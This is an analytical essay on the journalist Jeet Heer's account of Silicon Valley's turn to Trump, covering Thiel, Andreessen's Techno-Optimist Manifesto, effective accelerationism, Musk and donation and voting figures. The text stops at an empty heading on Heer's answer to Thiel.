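# Jeet Heer on the tech right: Thiel, Andreessen and Silicon Valley's turn to Trump

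## Jeet Heer, the tech right and Andreessen's manifesto

Jeet Heer is a Canadian journalist and critic who covers American politics for *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine. He often writes about the tech right, meaning the technology investors, founders and executives who support right-wing politics and, since 2024, mostly Donald Trump. Its best-known members are Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir; and Marc Andreessen, who with Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI and cryptocurrency companies. Heer usually calls such people plutocrats, meaning very rich people who turn their wealth into political power. He thinks their ideas, as well as their money, help explain why they moved towards Trump.

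Heer was a staff writer at *The New Republic* before *The Nation* made him its national affairs correspondent in June 2019. In the magazine's announcement, *New ‘Nation’ Editor D.D. Guttenplan Names Jeet Heer National-Affairs Correspondent* (2019), he said he was pleased to arrive when progressive politics were "now coming to the fore", and mentioned the Green New Deal and rising labour militancy. His monthly column, "Morbid Symptoms", began in February 2021. The Nation (2021) explained that the title comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote that while an old order is dying and a new one cannot be born, "a great variety of morbid symptoms appear". Heer's weekly podcast, *The Time of Monsters*, takes its name from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's looser rendering of the same passage. *The Nation welcomes back Heer as national affairs correspondent* (Ahmed, 2022) reported that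 the podcast started on Heer's Substack newsletter and moved to the magazine in May 2022. When he introduced the newsletter, Heer listed the monsters he had in mind, starting with plutocracy. He does not reserve the word for Republicans. In the list of his columns, *Morbid Symptoms*, the summary of a January 2023 piece calls Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency founder and Democratic donor, a "fallen plutocrat".

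Heer is more a commentator than a reporter on the billionaires. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) draws on Thiel's interview with *The New York Times*. His podcast episode *The Secret Clubhouse for Reactionary Plutocrats* (2025) starts from a colleague's column about the private group chats of rich technologists, and *How the Tech Billionaires Bought Radical Journalists* (2025) starts from a book by Eoin Higgins. His account therefore interprets a mostly public record.

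### From Thiel's speech to the inauguration

That record begins on 21 July 2016, when Thiel spoke at the Republican national convention. He was the first openly gay Republican to do so in 16 years, according to Drabold (2016) in *Read Peter Thiel’s Speech at the Republican National Convention*. News broke in October that he was giving $1.25 million to help elect Trump. Of this, $1 million went to the super PAC Make America Number 1 on 26 October, according to Fortune (2018). A super PAC is a committee that may spend without limit as long as it does not coordinate with the candidate.

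Silicon Valley did not follow Thiel in backing Trump in 2016. Thiel was an adviser to the start-up incubator Y Combinator, whose founder, Paul Graham, vocally opposed Trump. He also sat on the board of Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly criticised Trump. Fortune (2016) reported that the company "took pains" to distance itself from Thiel's convention speech. Heer therefore calls Thiel a trendsetter. He writes that in 2016 even billionaires who, like Thiel, wanted a much smaller government hesitated over Trump, because they saw his populism as a threat to the established order.

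Thiel served on Trump's transition committee after the election but seems to have sat out the 2020 campaign. The next politician he backed heavily was JD Vance, a venture capitalist who had once worked for him. Thiel spent $15 million supporting Vance's successful run for the Senate in Ohio in 2022. Accounts differ on how much this money mattered. Silverman (2024), in *It's Official*, also in *The Nation*, argues that Vance owes his seat to it, and the headline of Silverman (2024), *He Hates Democracy and Wants To Cheat Death*, calls Thiel the investor who "created" Vance. CBS News' *The billionaire who fueled JD Vance's rapid rise* calls him Vance's "most prominent benefactor", and Heer calls him a "notable patron". The milder wording is safer because Trump also endorsed Vance shortly before the primary, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

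Thiel then stopped giving. In August 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that "an extra $1 million or $10 million does not make any difference" and that he doubted the 2024 election would address stagnation, his long-standing complaint that Western technology and economies have slowed since about 1970. He would still vote for the Republican. That November the journalist Barton Gellman profiled him in *The Atlantic*. In a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Barton Gellman* (2023), Gellman explains that Thiel wanted his promise not to donate in print "so that he would not be tempted to go back on his word". According to The Daily Beast's *Peter Thiel*, he described his vote for Trump as "a not very articulate scream for help" and repeated hearsay that Trump had called him a "fucking scumbag" for refusing more money. Thiel kept his promise. Bloomberg Government's *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein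 Pump Millions Into Republican PAC* (2026) reports that he sat out the 2024 cycle and returned in February 2026 with $1.5 million for Club for Growth Action, a conservative committee.

Thiel, who had set the trend, was therefore absent, at least as a donor, when others in Silicon Valley turned to Trump within about a week in July 2024. On 13 July a gunman shot at Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, and Musk, who in March had promised not to back a candidate directly, endorsed him soon afterwards. Silverman doubts that the shooting changed Musk's mind, since he and Trump had reportedly been talking often for months. On 15 July Trump chose Vance as his running mate. The same week Andreessen and Horowitz announced on their podcast that they too would support Trump, because the future of their business was "literally at stake" (Hetzner, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*).

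At Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Tim Cook of Apple had prominent places in the Capitol Rotunda. This was a clear contrast with 2016, but attendance is weak evidence of their convictions, since large companies have business with every government and neither Zuckerberg nor Bezos had endorsed a candidate. The presence of the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who would replace democracy with rule by a kind of chief executive, perhaps reveals more about ideas. He attended an inaugural gala, and *Politico* described him as an informal guest of honour, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*.

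### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) on his firm's website on 16 October 2023, nine months before his endorsement. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* sets out his beliefs almost entirely in one-line declarations, most of which begin "We believe". The slogans rest on an argument, which goes roughly like this.

Andreessen argues that growth is progress, and that a society without it falls into zero-sum fighting and eventually collapses. In his account, growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use runs into physical and political limits, he says, which leaves technology as "the only perpetual source of growth". He thinks free markets are the best way to organise it because prices carry information that no central planner could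 collect, an argument he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He says markets also spread the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic".

Andreessen argues that technology and markets together form a "techno-capital machine", an upward spiral in which cheaper goods free up money, new demand creates new work, and the best ideas lead to better ones. In his account, intelligence and energy drive the spiral. He wants everyone to reach the energy use of rich countries and then to multiply it by a thousand, and he thinks the human population could pass 50 billion.

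The argument relies heavily on the Nordhaus figure, which supports only part of it. The figure is an average across past innovations and describes who receives the benefits. It does not show how evenly the 98% is distributed, or what to do about a technology that harms people who never bought it.

The same gap appears in what Andreessen writes about AI. He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He therefore believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". He is right that delay has victims, and people who call for caution often leave them out. But he counts only the deaths that delay would cause. If a rushed system can also kill, slowing down might save more people than it kills, and one has to estimate both numbers, which Andreessen does not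 try to do. "Existential risk", the usual name for the possibility that AI or some other technology destroys humanity, appears only in his list of hostile ideas.

The list of enemies is the best-known part of the manifesto. Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology for six decades under such names as sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. He also lists central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and the "ivory tower". He is harshest about the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe. He calls it "deeply immoral" and blames it for stopping civilian nuclear power. By the end of the section, however, he is also criticizing the people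 who hold the bad ideas, whom he describes as suffering from "resentment, bitterness, and rage".

After the supposed campaign, the first enemy Andreessen names in the manifesto is stagnation, which had long been a theme of Thiel's. Heer reports Thiel's claim that the two debated the subject in 2013, when Andreessen saw no problem, and that Andreessen has since changed his view to some degree. The manifesto is consistent with that claim, but people in Andreessen's line of work could have picked up the idea in many other places.

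One passage in Andreessen's manifesto drew attention because it adapts the seventh point of the Futurist Manifesto, which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published in 1909. Marinetti had demanded that poetry be a violent attack on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen replaces poetry with technology, writing that "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". He introduces the passage as a paraphrase of "a manifesto of a different time and place" without naming Marinetti there, but lists him among the 56 "patron saints" at the end. Vice pointed out that Marinetti was also one of the architects of Italian fascism.

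The borrowed sentence shows a taste for conquest and struggle that Andreessen's economic argument does not need, and it appears in a section titled "Becoming Technological Supermen". But it does not make him a fascist. He counts authoritarianism among his enemies and liberal democracies among the things worth defending, and his other saints include Ada Lovelace, Bertrand Russell, Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt.

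Andreessen writes that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and that some of its adherents are on the left. Meyer (2023) disputes this in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and it is hard to see how a text that names statism and socialism as enemies could be neutral. 404 Media found the libertarian content familiar and the timing more interesting, since the fight over AI regulation was just taking shape. Within weeks, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and The American Conservative noted that Andreessen loudly disapproved of it on Twitter.

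### Effective accelerationism

Much of the manifesto's outlook already existed online. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced a movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, several readers replied by asking what it was. In December 2023 it became public that the physicist Guillaume Verdon was behind the account.

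The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many effective altruists fear a catastrophe from AI, whereas followers of e/acc want technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible. According to Mother Jones, they believe profit-driven innovation is morally good and inevitable. They would rather invest in companies than give to charity. Beff Jezos called giving to charity "a waste" because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. The movement's main policy aim is deregulation, particularly of AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology, according to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), which treats Andreessen as its de facto spokesman.

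Andreessen declares a belief in accelerationism in the manifesto, defining it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", though he never uses the phrase "effective accelerationism". His patron saints include @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two of that movement's early voices. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes him as formalising a position that technology executives and Twitter posters already shared, which seems about right. He added the economics and his own standing as an investor.

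Andreessen differs on one point from the e/acc view described in *Mother Jones*, which is that acceleration is inevitable. Since something inevitable would not need a manifesto, he plainly thinks the enemies of acceleration could win.

Andreessen also softens the ideas of Nick Land, the British philosopher from whom he acknowledges taking the phrase "techno-capital machine". Land helped to found accelerationism and later championed the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic current to which Yarvin also belongs. Land was content for capital and machines to leave humanity behind, whereas Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us", though he offers no mechanism besides the market to keep it doing so.

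### Klein's criticism and Smith's defence

Heer appears to have published nothing on the manifesto or on effective accelerationism. The journalist Ezra Klein wrote about the manifesto in a *New York Times* column ten days after it came out, and New Savanna (2023) excerpts the column at length in *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism*. Klein finds Andreessen's views on technology crude and not very distinctive. He is more struck by how Andreessen combines a reactionary's disgust at modern society with a futurist's hopes, which he calls "reactionary futurism". Klein thinks Andreessen's real enemy is anyone who would tie technology to social goals or put limits on the people who build it.

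Klein's best evidence is that Andreessen passes over the huge advances in solar, wind and batteries, which owe a great deal to public policy. Andreessen dwells instead on the nuclear plants that America never built, where Klein agrees that regulators have been too heavy-handed. Klein is right about the omission, since the manifesto's section on energy covers fission and fusion but never mentions solar, wind or batteries. He suspects that the success story is missing because it would make heroes of the wrong people. He also predicts that reactionary futurism, though accelerationist in mood, will slow things down in practice, because its contempt for so much of society will turn voters against growth.

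Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, endorsed the manifesto. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he welcomes its enthusiasm after the gloomy 2010s, then makes his own case for techno-optimism. He distinguishes two kinds of optimism: the belief that many useful technologies remain to be found, and the belief that finding them will make life better. He holds both, with reservations, and thinks both depend on good policy. New technology gives a society more options, and Smith, who calls himself a humanist, wants people to have more choice. He admits that this is a moral intuition he cannot prove, and that China's digital surveillance is a serious challenge to it.

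Smith's tone is friendly, but his reservations are substantial. He agrees with Andreessen that inventors capture little of the value they create, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Smith argues that if most of the benefit goes to others, too few people will bother to invent, and markets alone will supply too little innovation. Governments therefore have to pay for some of it, as they did with the early internet, the Human Genome Project and the mRNA vaccines. So Smith doesn't count the state, bureaucracy or even monopolies as enemies, and he points out that the transistor came from the laboratory of a monopoly, Bell. He defends sustainability as an aim that more technology can serve. He also credits labour, consumer and environmental rules with making industrial technology tolerable, which is hard to reconcile with a manifesto that lists "risk management" under demoralisation.

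Klein and Smith agree on much, including the value of growth and the government's part in it. They disagree about whether the manifesto's list of enemies is central to it or an excess that could be removed. Smith's reading is more generous and probably more useful as economics, but Klein's is a better guide to Andreessen's politics. Someone who believed only the argument about growth could vote for either party and, on Smith's version, would want a government with a large research budget. The list of enemies is narrower, and many of its entries are terms that people who regulate technology companies use in their work.

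## Heer's explanation of why technology billionaires backed Trump

Heer explains the turn to Trump mainly by class interest. In his account, very rich people backed Trump because he would cut their taxes and regulate them less, because they feared what he might do to opponents, and because many of them are as autocratic as he is. Heer developed most of this explanation before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, so he was writing about the rich in general. Musk is the only technology billionaire he discusses at length.

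### Greed, fear and autocracy

Heer (2024) wrote *Why Plutocrats Are Rallying to Trump* in June 2024, after a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records. He noted that the verdict had hurt Trump with independent voters but drawn some very rich donors closer. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gave $300,000 and called Trump's indictments a "radicalizing event". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a Democrat, had just warned investors in *The Economist* that Trump would undermine the rule of law, on which capitalism depends. Hoffman thought that some of Trump's rich supporters hoped to become oligarchs under an autocrat, others feared retaliation, and others simply wanted lower taxes and softer regulation.

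Heer accepts Hoffman's list of motives but thinks Hoffman's warning is useless, because people with those motives will not listen to a lesson about the rule of law. He calls Trump "an accurate embodiment" of his class and describes Trump's wealthy supporters as "inherently autocratic". As evidence, he cites leaked messages from Off Leash, a WhatsApp group whose members discussed clamping down on democracy at home and assassinating enemies abroad. This evidence is thin, because the military contractor Erik Prince created the group and its members are a poor sample of the American rich.

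Heer's argument about taxes is much better. Trump's 2017 tax cuts favoured top incomes and were due to expire in 2025. Heer cites estimates that they had already cost the government about $2 trillion, and that extending them for a decade would cost another $3 trillion to $3.5 trillion. He thinks this "simple material fact" is enough to explain why the rich ignored people like Hoffman. If it is, the claim about their autocratic character adds little to the explanation.

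*Donald Trump's Billionaire Boys Club* (Heer, 2024), published a week before the election, opens with a remark by Kathryn Wylde, who led a lobby group for New York's business leaders. Wylde said wealthy Republicans had conveyed to her that they found the Democrats' threat to capitalism "more concerning than the threat to democracy from Trump". Heer concludes that these people understood Trump perfectly well. Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone, for example, had condemned the January 2021 attack on the Capitol but supported Trump again.

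Heer argues that the billionaires who stayed neutral did so out of fear. Jeff Bezos and Patrick Soon-Shiong, who own *The Washington Post* and the *Los Angeles Times*, had reportedly just stopped their papers from endorsing Kamala Harris. The *Post*'s publisher said the paper's decision was his own. Heer doesn't believe him, and points out that Trump had promised to punish his enemies, while Harris had made no such threat.

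The same article includes a *Forbes* count that is awkward for Heer, with 81 billionaires for Harris and only 52 for Trump. Heer replies that billionaires supplied about a third of the money raised by Trump's campaign and its allies, against about 6% on Harris's side. *Billionaires Buying Elections*, by Americans for Tax Fairness, similarly found that billionaires supplied 71% of what outside groups spent on attacking Harris. This is good evidence that Trump depended on billionaires, but it does not show that most billionaires preferred him, which one would expect if class interest explained their choices. In *The Democrats’ Choice* (Heer, 2025), he nevertheless wrote of "very few" good billionaires and "many more" bad ones, who "naturally gravitate to the GOP". That is hard to reconcile with the count he had published less than four months earlier.

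A taste for tax cuts also cannot by itself explain why some of the rich changed sides, because they liked tax cuts in 2016 and 2020 too, when most of Silicon Valley kept away from Trump. Heer's partial answer is that Biden and Harris had supported more government activism than the country had seen in a generation. On this view, the rich wanted the same things as before, but Democratic government had become more expensive for them. This seems plausible, and Andreessen and Horowitz say something very similar.

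### Musk as the main example

Heer's account of Musk relies more on character than on taxes. In *Elon Musk Is a Threat to Democracy* (Heer, 2023), he calls Musk "a state within the state" because the government had come to depend on companies he controlled. SpaceX was then NASA's only means of launching crews from American soil. Musk had also denied Ukraine's forces the use of Starlink, his satellite internet service, for an attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea. Heer himself favours negotiations with Russia, but he objects that no private citizen should be able to make such a decision. He compares Musk to Henry Ford, the carmaker who fought unions and promoted antisemitic propaganda, and thinks an "autocratic personality" drove the politics of both men. In Heer's view, Musk resents anyone who can stop him, whether a union, a regulator or a social movement.

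Heer took this further in *Elon Musk's Creepy Workplace Is Techno-Feudalism in Action* (Heer, 2024). The former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis and others use "techno-feudalism" to describe the technology industry's extreme inequality and monopoly power, which in their view make its owners resemble feudal lords. Heer finds the term "regrettably nebulous" as economics, since technology companies still operate under capitalism, but thinks it describes the manners of men like Musk well. He was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* report on allegations of sexual misconduct by Musk towards women at SpaceX. Musk has denied wrongdoing in the best-known case, which the company settled for $250,000. Two days after the report, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him of roughly $56 billion. Heer argues that a man used to such impunity will find even Biden's mild liberalism intolerable,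 and will be attracted to a politician who promises more of it.

The chronology does not support this argument. The alleged incidents date from the 2010s, and Heer himself notes that Musk voted for Obama twice, then for Hillary Clinton and Biden. If Musk had this character all along, it did not stop him from voting for Democrats for years, so something else must have changed. One possible cause, mentioned in a September 2024 essay in The New York Review of Books, is that Biden left Musk out of a White House meeting of electric-car makers in August 2021, reportedly because of Tesla's hostility to unions.

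By February 2025 Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump had created by executive order. He had reportedly gained access to the Treasury's payments system and was vowing to cancel grants. Heer (2025), in *Who Will Stop Elon Musk’s Coup?*, describes him as "a government within the government" and argues that he was taking over Congress's constitutional power to decide spending. Heer calls this "the very embodiment of oligarchy". Musk's power at DOGE is strong evidence of what he gained from his alliance with Trump, but weaker evidence of why he entered it. Still, Trump had talked of giving him a job in the administration well before the election, so the prospect of power could easily have been part of the motive.

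### The H-1B dispute

In December 2024 Trump's technology allies quarrelled publicly with his anti-immigration supporters over the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled foreign workers that Silicon Valley uses heavily. Trump had chosen Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as his senior policy adviser on AI. Laura Loomer, a far-right media personality with access to Trump, attacked the appointment and called Indian immigrants "third world invaders". Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, called the visa programme a scam.

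Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, the entrepreneur Trump had picked to lead DOGE with Musk, defended the visas. Musk said the Republican Party should expel its "hateful, unrepentant racists". Ramaswamy complained of an American culture that celebrates "the prom queen over the math olympiad champ". Trump sided with them and told the *New York Post* that he had always liked the visas. But Walsh (2024) points out in *The DOGE Bros Win a Battle Against the MAGA Faithful* that Trump had said in a 2016 debate that the country should end them.

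*In the GOP Civil War Over Immigration, Both Sides Are Racists* (Heer, 2025) criticises both sides of the dispute. Heer argues that Loomer and Bannon want to return to the overwhelmingly white America of the 1950s, with middle-class jobs largely reserved for the majority. Musk and Ramaswamy, he says, would accept a more multiracial but equally hierarchical country, with immigrants as its cheap labour. The left had criticised the visa for decades because it ties workers to their employer, which makes it hard for them to complain or bargain. Heer adds that Musk was supporting Alternative for Germany, a far-right party hostile to immigration, during the same weeks, and concludes that Musk is anti-racist only when he needs workers.

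Class interest explains the dispute rather well. Musk fought his new allies over the supply of labour before Trump took office, and he won. His support for the German party is also hard to reconcile with a principled defence of immigrants.

Some of the tech right also disagreed with Musk. In leaked messages quoted by The Bulwark, Andreessen called the combination of immigration and DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes) "politically lethal". He thought the two together shut most children of Trump's voters out of higher education and corporate jobs. On this point he sounds closer to Bannon than to Musk, even though Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm.

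### The reasons Andreessen and Horowitz gave

Andreessen and Horowitz gave taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their main reasons for endorsing Trump in July 2024. Biden had proposed a minimum income tax of 25% on households worth more than $100 million, which would count unrealised gains, or increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. Andreessen called the tax "the final straw". A start-up founder's wealth is mostly shares in one company, so when investors value the company more highly, the founder could owe tax on the gain without having received any cash to pay it. Andreessen argued that founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies, that few people would then bother to start one, and that venture capital would end.

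The New York Review of Books suggests another reason for investors to dislike the tax. They usually value private companies themselves and like the valuations to be high. Under Biden's plan, the tax authorities would have decided the valuations, and higher ones would have meant bigger tax bills. The essay also says the plan had no chance of passing Congress. That makes it a strange reason to change parties, unless Andreessen took it as a sign of where the Democrats were heading.

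The two men objected to Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They feared rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow, which would create what Andreessen called "an OPEC of AI". The order was fairly modest and mostly directed agencies to write guidelines and conduct studies, though it also required companies developing large models to give the government the results of their safety tests.

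They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, of trying to crush the cryptocurrency industry. Its chair, Gary Gensler, held that most digital currencies were securities and therefore subject to securities law. Hetzner points out that they did not mention the collapse of Bankman-Fried's fraudulent exchange, FTX, which was one cause of the tougher scrutiny.

So far this is close to Heer's account. Two investors announced that government policy threatened their business and that they would vote accordingly. They also believed that what was good for start-ups was good for America, which Heer would dispute.

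After the election, Andreessen gave a more dramatic account. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said not to bother founding start-ups, and that the government had pressed banks to cut off his business partners (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* about a meeting with senior White House staff in May 2024. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces the passage. According to Andreessen, the staff said that two or three large companies would control AI under direct government regulation, and that the government could classify areas of mathematics as it had once classified physics. Douthat objected that the Biden administration would describe its aim as keeping America ahead in AI while keeping dangerous technology from its enemies. The story depends on the word of Andreessen and Horowitz, although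 they had already reported the remark about physics in July 2024.

Andreessen also traced the break to long before Biden. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he described an unspoken bargain of the 1990s that he calls "the Deal". An entrepreneur could build a company, get rich and give the money away, and in return the press and the government would admire him. Under the Deal, Andreessen kept voting for Democrats, except in 2012, when he voted for Mitt Romney. He supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. He says the Deal began to break down in 2013, when radicalised graduates joined technology companies and started making political demands. In Douthat's interview, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, he claims that the typical new Harvard graduate of that year thought capitalism and technology were evil.

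The economist Paul Krugman finds this absurd. In *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, he cites a Brookings report that found that confidence in technology companies had fallen well beyond graduates of elite universities. Krugman is right about the public, but Andreessen was mostly talking about his experience of the companies' own staff, and the group chats partly support his account.

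### The group chats

Heer discussed the chats with his colleague Chris Lehmann on his podcast in May 2025. Heer introduced the chats as places where the technology elite complained about "wokeness" and celebrated Trump's policies for plutocrats, and asked Lehmann why such people were becoming open supporters of autocracy. In *The Group Chat From Hell Has Been Exposed*, Lehmann (2025) had found little in the chats besides self-congratulation and fantasies of persecution. Andreessen talked of free debate, but Lehmann thought he wanted only debate that confirmed his existing beliefs.

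Both men relied on Ben Smith's *The group chats that changed America* (2025). Smith had interviewed about 20 participants in the chats for the news site Semafor. Krishnan set up many of the early groups in the spring of 2020, and Andreessen was their most energetic member. Two participants told Smith that members of these groups rarely mentioned Trump. Executives asked one another how to handle employees who wanted them to declare support for Black Lives Matter or transgender rights. They also planned how to defeat San Francisco's progressive district attorney.

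A separate group brought Andreessen together with liberal writers who had signed a public letter defending open debate. It broke up in July 2021, after two of its members helped write an article against laws that banned the teaching of "critical race theory". In May 2022 Andreessen asked the conservative academic Richard Hanania to set up a group chat of "smart right-wing people". Hanania left a year later, after he had objected to Trump's false claims about the 2020 election and felt that the others did not want to hear it.

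The messages have mostly disappeared, so this history depends on what participants remembered and were willing to tell a journalist. It is still the best evidence about timing. Andreessen was seeking the company of right-wingers 17 months before Biden's order on AI and two years before the meeting at the White House. Those events may have settled his decision, but they cannot have started his move to the right. The trouble with employees came earlier, as he says.

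Heer could make more use of Andreessen's complaint, which many people would call cultural but which was also an employer's complaint. An argument between owners and staff over who decides what a company stands for is a class conflict, even if it doesn't affect anyone's taxes.

### Self-interest and grievance

Andreessen and Horowitz's donations suggest that business motivated them more than revenge. They gave to Right For America, a pro-Trump super PAC, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). But GoLocalProv's *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors* reports that most of their giving went to a pro-cryptocurrency group that supported and opposed candidates of both parties. Donors who mainly wanted to punish the Democrats would not have funded a group that supported Democratic candidates.

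Andreessen accused Biden of favouring big technology companies, yet complained that regulators were stopping those companies from buying start-ups. Someone opposed to corporate size on principle would have welcomed the regulators' decisions. The New York Review of Books attributes his position to the way venture capital makes money. A firm can profit either when a start-up it backs grows into the next Google or when Google buys it.

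These are the interests of a particular business, though, and other billionaires don't share all of them. Hoffman and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz faced the same proposed tax but supported the Democrats. The essay observes that almost all of Trump's Silicon Valley supporters were venture capitalists, whose business was in trouble. American venture funds raised a record $173 billion in 2022 and 60% less in 2023. Interest rates had risen, fewer start-ups were going public, and Biden's antitrust policy discouraged takeovers. Some investors also hoped that Trump would buy more from the military and border-surveillance companies they had funded.

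This explains who moved, and when, better than Heer's argument about the rich in general, but it doesn't explain Hoffman, who is also a venture capitalist. Grievance may account for some of the difference. Horowitz praised Obama because he was "always interested in what business had to say", and the essay treats this as the complaint of a man who feels ignored. Krugman, in *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, likewise puts more weight on wounded pride than on anything Biden's regulators did.

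The political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that interests and ideas can be separated so neatly. In Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, he describes Silicon Valley's thinking as "drunk on its own business model", with each wild premise leading to a wilder claim. This seems right about Andreessen, who probably believes what he says about start-ups and also profits from it. Greed, as Heer calls it, may predict how such a person votes, but it poorly describes what he thinks he is doing.

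### How many people turned

Far fewer people in Silicon Valley turned to Trump than the publicity suggested. Besides Musk, The New York Review of Books counted about a dozen high-ranking figures there who had publicly backed him by late summer 2024. It called Trumpism "a minority tendency within the tech patriciate". Eight of the top 20 contributors to Biden's campaign had come from Silicon Valley.

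The final donation figures look different because of Musk, who gave $291.5 million, more than anyone else in the country, according to the OpenSecrets data in Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election*. That was almost six times as much as the $50.7 million from Moskovitz, the largest Democratic donor from technology on the list, who came ninth. Andreessen came tenth. Without Musk, the list would show no clear turn to Trump by the industry, especially as much of Andreessen's money went to the cryptocurrency group. However, Fortune (2024) warns that figures for individuals leave out gifts through companies, nonprofits and "dark money" groups, which can be substantial.

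Ordinary voters in the region did not move to Trump in large numbers either. He won 28.1% of the vote in Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, against 68.0% for Harris, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Santa Clara County*. His share was about three points higher than in 2020, but akashic's *Santa Clara County, California* shows that his vote count fell slightly, from 214,612 to 210,924. The Democratic vote fell by about 107,000. Across five Bay Area counties, Harris received 389,000 fewer votes than Biden had, according to Rogue Valley Times' *In Kamala Harris’ home county, 1 in 5 Biden voters disappeared* (2024). Some people must have switched from Biden to Trump, though the totals cannot show how many, but the main change was that Democrats lost votes that Trump did not gain.

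## Thiel's theory of stagnation and Heer's reply

Heer takes on the ideas of the tech right most directly in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, which *The Nation* published on 30 June 2025. He was responding to a long interview that Thiel had given a few days earlier to Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at *The New York Times*. In it Thiel defended his thesis that the West has stagnated since about 1970. Heer accepts that something slowed but rejects Thiel's explanation and remedy. He concludes that Thiel and his friends have given up on the rest of humanity.

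### Thiel's case

Thiel had set out the thesis in "The End of the Future", a 2011 essay for *National Review*. His simplest example was speed. In a passage quoted in *Whither Hence?* (Pollack, 2011), he observed that travel had become faster for centuries, with better sailing ships, then railways, then cars and aircraft, but that "We are no longer moving faster". Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had stopped flying in 2003, and nothing had replaced it.

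One example cannot establish a general slowdown, and Thiel thought the sciences had become too specialised for anyone to compare progress across all of them. He therefore looked for indirect evidence in incomes. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* reproduces his argument that real technological progress should normally make people more prosperous, so if incomes have barely grown, perhaps technology has barely progressed either. The argument is weaker than it looks, and Thiel half admits this when he says that "other factors" may offset the gains. If company owners take most of the benefit, ordinary incomes can stand still while technology improves quickly.

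In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel called the computer and internet revolution "the one big exception" to stagnation, though he thought even that had lost its charm because most people felt left behind. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* quotes a debate with Andreessen in which Thiel was more dismissive. He said that an iPhone has as much computing power as the Apollo missions had, and that people use it to throw angry birds at pigs and send each other pictures of their cats.

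Thiel blames the slowdown on culture. He told Douthat that "the hippies did win", and dated their victory to the Woodstock festival, three weeks after the Moon landing of July 1969. In Heer's summary, Thiel thinks Western countries then adopted an ideology of peace and safety that held technology back, and that environmentalism has made things worse. Thiel backed Trump as a bet on disruption, hoping that Trump would at least start a conversation about why progress had stalled. He now calls that hope "a preposterous fantasy".

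Thiel claimed to have changed other minds besides Andreessen's. He said he had argued about stagnation with Eric Schmidt of Google in 2012 and Jeff Bezos in 2014. He said all three men had denied that it was a problem, but they "have, to varying degrees, updated and adjusted". Thiel considers this change "deeply linked" to Silicon Valley's move away from Democrats like Obama and towards Trump.

Heer largely takes Thiel's word for it, and writes that the stagnation thesis has had "a profound influence" on Thiel's peers. The evidence is thin because it comes from Thiel, who would get the credit. Andreessen attacks stagnation in his manifesto, but it was not among the main reasons he gave for backing Trump. Bezos endorsed nobody in 2024, and Schmidt had been a prominent supporter of both Obama and Hillary Clinton. People can easily believe that progress has slowed, as Heer does, without wanting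 Trump as president.

### Heer's answer

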